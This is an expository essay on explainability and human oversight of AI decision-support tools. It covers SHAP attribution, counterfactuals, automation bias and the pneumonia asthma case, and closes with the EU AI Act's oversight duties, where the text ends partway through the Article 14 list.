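# Explainability and human oversight of AI decision support at work

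## What operators, black-box models and explanations are

Decision support is software that gives a prediction or recommendation while a person makes the decision. Radiologists, social workers and factory inspectors all use it. The operator is the person who works with the system's output and can accept or overrule it. Explainability is roughly the system's capacity to give people understandable and relevant information about how it reaches its results. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the European aviation safety regulator. Human oversight is the work people do to monitor and correct the system. People often claim that an operator can do this job only if the AI's behaviour comes with an explanation the operator understands. Whether that is true depends a good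 deal on what these terms mean, and people use them loosely.

Suppose a maintenance engineer uses a model that estimates a 70% risk that a pump will fail this week. The engineer has to choose between stopping the production line to open the pump, which would lose a shift's output, and leaving the pump running, which may lose several days' output if it fails.

Acting on the number alone is a poor policy, because developers may tune such models to miss few breakdowns and accept many false alarms in return. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (2026) reports an extreme case from heavy trucks. On test data, its model correctly identified 51 of the 60 vehicles in the most urgent class but put 3,052 vehicles in that class altogether, so someone has to pick out the 51 from the other 3,001.

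The engineer's role also depends on whether a decision needs their approval to take effect. If the line stops only when the engineer signs a stop order, the engineer is "in the loop", because no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. If the control system will stop the line in ten minutes unless the engineer cancels, the engineer is "on the loop", monitoring the system and able to intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person who must sign to a gate and the person who may cancel to a switch. By the paper's test, an engineer whose signature is compulsory is in the loop even if signing has become routine and they no longer read the orders. This is one reason European law requires human oversight to include a real capacity to intervene.

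### Black boxes and scoring tables

The model behind the 70% may be a neural network that puts weeks of readings from dozens of sensors through millions of multiplications. This is called a black-box model because people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts a model as a black box when its owner keeps the workings secret, so a simple formula inside a pump vendor's sealed product would qualify.

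An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For the pump, it could be a short scoring table that gives three points for strong vibration, two for a hot casing and one for a bearing more than two years old, and raises an alert at five points. The engineer can add up the score by hand, and can also see what the table leaves out, such as another crew's lubricant change yesterday, and allow for it.

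The usual reason for buying the neural network is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth wherever the data consist of meaningful, well-organised quantities, and reports that in a project on failures in New York's electricity grid the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. A pump's temperature and service history are meaningful, well-organised data, but its raw vibration signal is less clearly so.

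If the model is a black box, any explanation the engineer gets is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the output. It can be global, describing what the model generally responds to, or local, describing a single prediction. The engineer with the 70% alert needs a local explanation. *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events* (2024), a study of fault detection in compressed-air units, says that maintenance workers planning a repair also need local explanations, while global ones help engineers see which components are critical.

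### Feature attribution, worked through

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known version, Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally.

Suppose the pump model has two inputs, vibration and temperature. It gives a risk of 10% with neither reading, 40% with only vibration, 20% with only temperature, and 70% with both. The explanation has to divide the 60-point rise from 10% to 70% between the two inputs.

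Vibration's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added. Vibration raises the risk from 10 to 40 if it is added first, but from 20 to 70 if temperature is already known. Shapley's rule averages the contribution over every possible order.

| Order in which the model learns the readings | Points added by vibration | Points added by temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then temperature | 30 (from 10 to 40) | 30 (from 40 to 70) |
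| Temperature, then vibration | 50 (from 20 to 70) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

Vibration gets 40 points and temperature 20, and together they make up the 60. For any number of inputs the credit of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a group of inputs already given to the model, and *v(S)* is the model's prediction from that group alone. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

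The rule is appealing because, as Lundberg and Lee show, it is the only one of its type that meets three conditions. The credits and the starting value must add up to the prediction. A missing input must get no credit. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall.

The result still does not show how the two readings interact. Vibration alone adds 30 points and temperature alone adds 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when the two readings occur together, and the rule splits them evenly, which gives vibration 40 and temperature 20. A model in which vibration always added 40 points and temperature always added 20 would produce the same explanation. An engineer who reads it therefore cannot tell whether heat and vibration compound each other, which a mechanic would probably want to know. *Neuro-symbolic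 AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review of the field, lists among SHAP's drawbacks that adding up separate contributions can oversimplify complex dependencies.

Most models cannot run with a blank input, so a method that treats the temperature as unknown has to fill in a value. It can use a fixed reference value, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a neutral one rarely exists, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can shift the whole attribution. Zero vibration, for example, is not neutral for a pump, because it means the pump is switched off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts two broader approaches. The interventional approach measures how the prediction changes after forcing an input to a baseline value, regardless of the others. The conditional approach estimates the expected prediction given the known readings.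 The two agree only when the inputs are independent of each other, and a pump's are not, since a worn bearing raises both vibration and temperature.

Suppose that under the conditional approach strong vibration alone makes a high temperature probable, so the model gives 60% from vibration alone and 50% from temperature alone. The same averaging then gives vibration 35 points and temperature 25, even though the model, the pump and the 70% prediction have not changed. Calculating the credits exactly takes four predictions for two inputs but more than a million for twenty, so software usually estimates them.

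### Other ways to explain the same 70%

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. If the plant's alarm threshold is 50%, the engineer might read that with vibration a third lower, the risk would have been below 50%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for black-box models in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It does not require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. The method searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, but that change may be impossible in practice. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle model that recommends saving fuel by keeping the current speed and turning off the engine. For the pump, a cooler casing at the same load and vibration may be just as impossible. Several changes may also bring the risk under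 the threshold, and the engineer then has to guess which one matters.

An explanation by similar past cases shows the engineer earlier pumps with nearly the same readings and what happened to them. For example, it might show that seven of the ten closest matches failed within a week. Engineers already reason this way. The weakness is that the software measures similarity only on the inputs it has, so two pumps can match on vibration and temperature even though one of them stands on a cracked foundation.

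A heatmap is an overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. If the model works from a thermal photograph, the overlay might highlight the pump bearing nearest the motor. Maintenance software draws similar maps over a grid of sensors and times, colouring, for example, the vibration readings from Monday night. Rudin objects that a heatmap shows where the model found something relevant but not what it did with it. In Rudin's example, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence that it shows a transverse flute. A bright patch over the pump's bearing could likewise appear whether the model rates the risk high or low.

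Written reasons give the explanation in sentences, such as "Vibration at the motor-side bearing has doubled since Monday while the casing has warmed, which suggests bearing wear." *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) describes a system that does something similar for the compressors of a Portuguese metro operator. It traces the path that a case takes through the model's decision trees, picks out the readings that crossed a threshold, and shows a text description next to charts on the control panel. For an oil leak, those readings include a high flow rate. Short rules are a similar kind of explanation. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, the rule for one air leak had a single condition, which pointed to the faulty valve, while a Shapley diagram of the same alarm attributed it to several features. The rules identified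 the cause of all three failures that the study examined, but that is a small sample.

### Faithful, comprehensible, verifiable

The engineer could reasonably ask three different things of any of these explanations, and it is easy to take one for another.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. It is comprehensible if its intended reader can understand and use it in the time available. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the first property "explanation accuracy" and the second "meaningful", and distinguishes both from whether the system's decision was correct. It also notes that the two can conflict, since a detailed account may be accurate but useless to its audience, while a brief one is clear but incomplete. Advice is verifiable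 if the operator can use the explanation to check the advice against the case itself, which in the pump example means inspecting the pump.

A printout of every multiplication in the neural network would be perfectly faithful, but no engineer could use it. A fluent but unfaithful explanation is more worrying. Suppose the vendor adds a text generator trained on old repair reports, and it writes paragraphs about bearing wear when the model based its 70% mostly on the date of the last service. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that training on human-written explanations makes the text plausible, meaning convincing to people, but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. Rudin describes the same problem in explanation methods that don't generate text, which can reproduce a model's predictions almost perfectly while using a different input that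 is correlated with the one the model used. For example, such a method could attribute a prediction to the pump's temperature when the model used only vibration.

Testing a model can show whether an explanation is faithful to it, which reading the explanation more carefully cannot do. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines, drew heatmaps over the sensor readings, and then blanked out the 20% of cells that each map marked as most important. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change a lot. It changed by about 35 operating cycles with two of the mapping methods, but by only 13 with a third, which uses a network's internal "attention" weights. The third map belonged to a different type of network, so the results are not directly comparable. All three maps barely changed when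 the researchers added 5% noise to the readings, so a heatmap can be stable and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will pass every such test, and would prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

Even if the attribution of 40 points to vibration and 20 to temperature is faithful, it doesn't show the engineer whether 70% is right. The engineer can understand it in seconds and confirm that the vibration reading is high, but can't tell from it whether a reading that high means failure within the week. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make this criticism of feature attribution in general and contrast it with a route drawn through a maze. Without an explanation, the only way to check an AI's claim that a maze has a way through is to solve the maze.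 If the AI also draws the route, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

For the pump, an explanation that names a part is the closest equivalent to a route drawn through the maze. If the explanation is "The motor-side bearing is worn", the engineer can check that bearing with a handheld vibration meter. The check is imperfect because it tests only the diagnosis behind the forecast, and nobody can verify the forecast itself before the week is out. It is also better at supporting a forecast than at ruling one out. A sound bearing does not show that the rest of the pump is sound, just as an illegal route does not prove that the maze has no exit.

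Advice can be verifiable even when the explanation is unfaithful. If a bearing fault is the reason given in the generated text, and the engineer finds the bearing loose, stopping the line is the right decision, even though the model actually used the service date. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to the individual decision, though they grant that it may help people who debug a model or ask whether it will work elsewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about readers who take the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They also warn that better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although every heatmap would misrepresent how the classifier reached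 its answer.

### Trust and reliance

Any effect an explanation has comes through the engineer. Everyday language also confuses the engineer's trust in a model with reliance on it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether the engineer stops the line. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An engineer may trust the model and leave the pump running because there is no spare bearing in the building, or distrust it and stop the line because company rules say so. A questionnaire on trust is therefore weak evidence about what operators will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice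 was 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unaccounted for.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. In an influential 1997 article on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called the former "misuse" and used "disuse" for rejecting what automation can do. How often an operator agrees with the system measures none of these, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of the metrics. If 80 of 100 stop-or-run recommendations are right, an engineer who overrules exactly the 20 wrong ones makes 100 correct decisions. An engineer who overrules 20 at random will, on average, reject 16 good recommendations and catch 4 bad ones. That gives 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 from following every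 recommendation, yet both engineers agreed with the model 80 times. When an engineer and a model together do better than either would alone, researchers call it complementary performance.

These calculations require knowing which recommendations were right. That is not obvious when the model gives a pump a 70% risk of failing within the week, since three in ten such pumps should survive even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If the engineer stops and repairs the pump, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Experiments mostly avoid the problem by using tasks with known answers.

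Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error this bias can cause. In an omission error, both the system and the person miss a problem, as when a pump overheats without triggering an alert and nobody checks it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

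Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that was right about 94% of the time. On six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for those without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student avoided all six errors, although they could have checked every instruction against gauges and a map on the same screen, which they had been told were always accurate. The same students put the aid's accuracy at only about 82%, so "blind trust" does not describe their behavior well. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89% of events, against about 84% for the others. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds automation bias in experts as well, and concludes that neither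 training nor instructions prevent it.

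## The argument that operators must understand the AI, and the case against it

The students in Skitka's experiment followed wrong instructions even though gauges on the same screen would have exposed the mistake. One possible remedy is to give operators more insight into the automation itself, so that they can tell when its advice is likely to be wrong. Many people go further and hold that an operator cannot do the job without such insight. Their argument has five steps:

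1. The operator is answerable for the decision.
2. The AI is sometimes wrong.
3. The AI's average accuracy does not tell the operator whether this particular answer is wrong.
4. Only some grasp of the AI's grounds for the answer can tell the operator that.
5. So the operator must receive those grounds in a form they can comprehend.

The engineer who signs the order to stop the pump has to defend it to the plant manager, and the model has raised false alarms before. Knowing that the model is right 80% of the time doesn't tell the engineer whether today's alert is false, but learning that the alert is based on a sensor that came loose yesterday would. The engineer can use that information only if it is given in terms like "vibration at the motor-side bearing" rather than as a list of network weights.

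The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a person who answers for a decision ought to be able to tell when the advice behind it is wrong. An operator who can't might be there only to take the blame. The argument claims that comprehensible grounds are necessary for good oversight, not that they are sufficient. An operator with ten seconds per case, for example, could have such grounds and still oversee the AI poorly. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green, a critic of oversight policies who doubts that people can oversee algorithms effectively at all.

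*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2016 call for research proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, states the argument clearly. It describes a user who depends on an AI system's output "and therefore needs to understand the rationale". One example is an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged certain activity for further investigation. Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that such algorithms often raise false alarms, and that the analyst must decide which recommendations to report as evidence and which to pursue.

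DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Besides getting reasons for individual answers, users were supposed to learn a system's general strengths and weaknesses, predict how it would behave in new situations, and perhaps correct its mistakes. From May 2017 the programme supported eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe a plan to test the benefits by having people do the same tasks with full explanations, partial ones or none, and measuring their performance as well as their satisfaction.

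In medicine, the argument relies more on responsibility. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) collects several versions of it. Some authors worry that physicians will act on outputs without understanding the reasons for them, and others that opacity will hide faulty inferences or make it unclear who is liable when a patient is harmed.

### Why a more accurate AI is harder to correct

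A short calculation shows how good the operator's grasp has to be. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether to stop the line, and the AI answers correctly in a share *a* of cases. The operator wrongly overrules a share *f* of the right answers and rightly overrules a share *d* of the wrong ones. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. The accuracy of the operator and the AI together is therefore

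$$a(1-f)+(1-a)d$$

The first term covers the right answers that the operator leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong answers that the operator corrects. The total is higher than *a*, the accuracy of the AI alone, only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, which means

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

More than half of the operator's interventions must be correct. This gets harder as the AI improves, because more of the answers the operator could override are already right.

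| AI's accuracy | Right and wrong answers per 1,000 | *d*/*f* must exceed | Wrongful overrulings that cancel the benefit of catching half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 and 200 | 4 | 100 |
| 95% | 950 and 50 | 19 | 25 |
| 99% | 990 and 10 | 99 | 5 |

An operator who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 6% of its right answers has a ratio of 10. With an AI that is 80% accurate, this operator raises the accuracy of the final decisions to 87.2%. With the same skill, the operator lowers accuracy to 92.3% if the AI is 95% accurate, and to 93.7% if it is 99% accurate. The engineer in the earlier example who overruled 20 recommendations at random had a ratio of 1, which helps only if the AI is wrong more often than right.

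The ratio also gives a test for explanations, which help only if they make right and wrong answers look different to the operator. At 95% accuracy, overruling helps only if its trigger is more than 19 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. An explanation that only makes operators more trusting lowers both *f* and *d*, and one that only makes them more suspicious raises both.

The calculation gives every error the same weight, which is often unrealistic. If the mistakes the engineer catches are ten times as harmful as the ones the engineer introduces, the threshold at 95% falls from 19 to 1.9. But when there are more than two possible answers, the operator can replace one wrong answer with another, so the formula understates the difficulty of the task.

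Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive an equivalent inequality in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, and add a matching one for beating the unaided person. They then examine seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can make people less willing to correct it. They may be right, but clinicians who are weaker at a task than the AI would probably correct it badly even if they tried just as hard, and seven studies cannot separate the two explanations.

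Someone who accepts the five steps will say this result shows that operators facing an accurate AI need much better information about it, while someone who rejects them may conclude from the same result that operators should not interfere with an accurate AI.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the example that best supports the argument, which comes from American medicine. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived,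 so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The project rejected the networks anyway. A less accurate system trained on the same data had produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team showed this rule to the doctors. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that sent asthmatics home as low-risk patients would have denied them the treatment that was keeping them alive.

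Testing accuracy could not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Learning the asthma pattern would have improved a network's accuracy on those patients.

The team knew ways to fix the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but worried more about what else the networks might have learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that if pregnant patients had also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home without anyone noticing. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it.

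Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible interpretable model on 14,199 patients from one of the old datasets. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j s_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

*p* is the predicted probability of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each *s* with one subscript is a curve showing how a single input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *s* with two subscripts is a colour map for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 curves and 10 maps, few enough for a doctor to look at all of them. Asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these too. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve without retraining the model.

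This is strong evidence that somebody should be able to read a model before patients depend on it, but weaker evidence that the operator must understand each answer. Developers and doctors caught the asthma rule while reviewing whole models, with time to discuss what they found. They also found it in a different model from the networks they rejected, and inferred that the networks had learned it too. A doctor on a night shift might have missed the problem if shown only "low risk" and would probably have noticed it if shown "asthma: lowers risk", but the project didn't test either case.

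The case also depended on doctors' knowledge of hospital admissions, which no model contained. Rudin notes that an "explanation" in this field describes how a model works, not how the world works. The readable rule was an explanation in that sense, so doctors still had to work out the reason for it.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard in step 4. According to Hatherley and colleagues, his examples include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and lithium, which has been used for half a century although why it stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors were still accountable for these prescriptions, and could justify them because the drugs worked. London thinks patients care more about whether something works than about why. He calls a blanket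 preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge some support for his view from a study with citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

The comparison with drugs is only partly convincing. A doctor who prescribes lithium can watch the patient and change the treatment, but one who sends a pneumonia patient home because of a low risk score may not get the chance to correct a mistake. A drug trial also supports a general policy of giving the drug to patients of a certain kind, whereas step 3 concerns the individual answer. London's defenders could accept this and reply that following a well-tested system is also a policy. The doctor would then be responsible for choosing the system and using it on suitable patients,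 but not for spotting each wrong answer. This position is coherent, but it changes what step 1 means, and a hospital that adopted it would have to tell its doctors about the change.

A supporter of London could also read the asthma case differently. The networks correctly estimated how likely a patient is to die given the care such patients usually get, which is what their data could show. The mistake would have been to use that estimate to decide who gets care. On this reading, patients need a clear statement of what a model predicts and a careful trial of the decision it supports more than they need a readable model. But someone first had to notice that the risk of death under usual care was the wrong basis for that decision, and in this case they noticed because of a readable rule. A trial might also have revealed the problem, but only after asthmatic patients had been sent home.

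Hatherley and colleagues reply instead that accuracy on test data does not guarantee better health, because clinicians still have to interpret the output and act on it. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, and report that this is more likely when the algorithm seems opaque. A less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This is a prediction about clinicians' behaviour, and Hatherley and colleagues grant that it will often be unclear in advance which model would help patients more.

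Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend black boxes on more theoretical grounds in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a result if the process behind it reliably gives correct results, even if no one can follow that process. Most people trust a digital thermometer on the same basis.

In a published reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but point out that someone can be justified in believing something without being justified in acting on it. For instance, a surgeon may have good reason to believe a system's diagnosis that a tumour is malignant and still not know whether to operate, because that also depends on the patient's other illnesses and wishes, and on whether the system has already taken them into account. Véliz and colleagues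 note that Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability alone settles the ethical question.

Reliability has another limit, which matters more for step 3. A system is reliable only over some range of cases. A pump model might be right 95% of the time across a company's plants but only 60% of the time on pumps with a new type of seal, so the 95% figure should not reassure an engineer who has just fitted one. But this engineer needs to know which pumps the developers tested, and the model's reasons for today's alert may not show that. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma report that using reliability as an alternative to transparency was among their commentators' most prominent worries.

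### Whether people are any easier to understand

Zerilli and co-authors ask in a 2019 paper whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote, they observe that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A senior mechanic may be right for years about when a pump "sounds wrong" without ever being able to describe the sound. If the plant stops the line on the mechanic's word, it seems inconsistent to refuse an equally accurate model because its outputs can't be explained.

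Hatherley and colleagues consider this a powerful objection to banning opaque systems, but think it leaves room to prefer interpretable ones. A mechanic also differs from a model in practical ways. The engineer can ask the mechanic whether the noise might come from yesterday's lubricant change, and the mechanic will understand the question. The engineer also knows roughly when mechanics make mistakes, such as at the end of a double shift or on unfamiliar equipment. Neural networks can fail on cases that look easy to a person, so experience with human error is a poor guide to theirs. Still, Zerilli and co-authors' point applies to operators too. If people invent reasons afterwards, an operator's explanation of why they overruled the AI is weak evidence that they were right, and a record of how those decisions turned out is better evidence.

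In a 2020 paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. Step 4 is open to this criticism because it requires "some grasp of the AI's grounds". If knowing about the pump model's 40 points for vibration and 20 for temperature counts as such a grasp, the requirement is easy to meet but may not help anyone find an error. If only a full account of the computation counts, no operator could meet the requirement.

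One way to answer Krishnan is to define the requirement by its purpose. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond its training data and to get the best decisions out of clinicians and machines together. A plant could likewise ask for explanations that help engineers catch alerts caused by faulty sensors, and then test whether they do. Anyone who takes this approach concedes a good deal to Krishnan, though, because any other method of catching faulty sensors would serve equally well.

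### Spotting errors without the AI's grounds

The word "only" makes step 4 vulnerable. An engineer with a handheld vibration meter can discover that an alert is wrong without knowing anything about the model. An AI can also flag an answer as doubtful without giving a reason.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested both possibilities in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI that checks the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models, and compared it with raters recruited online. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the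 rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

This worked without anyone having to understand the AI's reasoning. The threshold formula helps explain why. *d*/*f* would have to exceed about 7 for someone reviewing every sentence, but only about 1.5 for someone reviewing the 280 doubtful ones.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters different kinds of help with the doubtful sentences. When the raters saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, they did better if the AI was right and no worse if it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The quotations made it easier to check the sentence itself, so in this case verifiable advice helped more than the AI's account of its reasoning. However, the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and fact-checking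 suits this kind of help unusually well because the evidence can often be found with a search.

Confidence scores also miss important errors that the AI makes consistently. They flag cases where the AI's answers vary, but a network trained on the pneumonia data could have given the same dangerous answer, that asthmatic patients were low-risk, in every one of 50 runs. Step 4 is too strong as a claim about every error, since confidence scores and independent checks catch some of them. It is more plausible as a claim about systematic errors that the AI makes confidently and the operator cannot quickly check.

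### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Rudin agrees that people should understand the models behind high-stakes decisions, but rejects post-hoc explanation as the way to achieve this. If an explanation can misdescribe the model, as Rudin argues, the operator has reason to doubt the explanation as well as the model. Even a faithful explanation may not show that the model's answer is right. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, software highlights the features of a breast scan that led to a high-risk rating, but this gives a physician who disagrees with the rating little reason to accept it.

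Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces accuracy. DARPA based its programme on an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate that tension with a graph that shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable, but they call the graph "notional" and it does not plot measurements. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for well-organised data. In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, she argues that people who can interpret a model's results can process the data better in the next round, and that this can outweigh a small initial difference between methods. Rudin and Joanna Radin have also suggested that an interpretable model may always be possible and that developers have simply not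 been trying to build one.

Caruana and colleagues measured how well each method performed on the pneumonia data and on records from a large hospital, which they used to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each method.

| Method | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
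| Curves for single inputs | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves plus maps for pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The model with curves and maps came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other, which supports Rudin. But logistic regression, which is also interpretable, was clearly behind on readmissions, and in the 1990s it trailed the neural networks by 0.09 on one dataset. How much accuracy is lost therefore depends on which interpretable method a developer uses, and the accurate ones took years to develop.

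Calling a model interpretable also means less as the model grows. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that contributed most to the risk for each of three patients, and did not try to examine the model as a whole. An operator would see something much like a feature attribution, except that the contributions are necessarily faithful, because they are the numbers the model adds up.

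Both datasets consist of well-organised records, the kind of data for which Rudin's case is strongest. For images, Rudin and Radin cite studies that built interpretability into deep networks without losing much accuracy. It is much harder to imagine a scoring table that could do what Jain and colleagues' fact-checker does with free text.

Even where interpretability does reduce accuracy, it may still lead to better decisions. Suppose a black-box model is right 95% of the time and operators simply accept its answers, while an interpretable model is right 93% of the time and lets operators catch half of its errors. If operators wrongly overrule 1% of the interpretable model's right answers, 95.6% of the final decisions are right, slightly more than with the black box. If they wrongly overrule 3%, only 93.7% are right, and London's warning about less accurate models applies.

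## What laws and regulators require operators to understand

The main European and American rules require that certain people be able to interpret an AI system's output, overrule it, contest it or take similar actions. They do not require developers to choose an interpretable model over a more accurate black box, and most do not clearly require an explanation of each output.

### The EU's AI Act

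The AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The second is AI that is, or is part of, a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital whose radiologists work with AI.

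Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For example, an engineer who has just fitted a new type of seal needs to know whether that could affect the system's accuracy. The duty to explain outputs is weaker. The instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor whose system has no such capacity could argue that there is nothing to describe, but would still have to show that deployers can interpret the output.

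*Article 14* concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- to remain aware of automation bias
- to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
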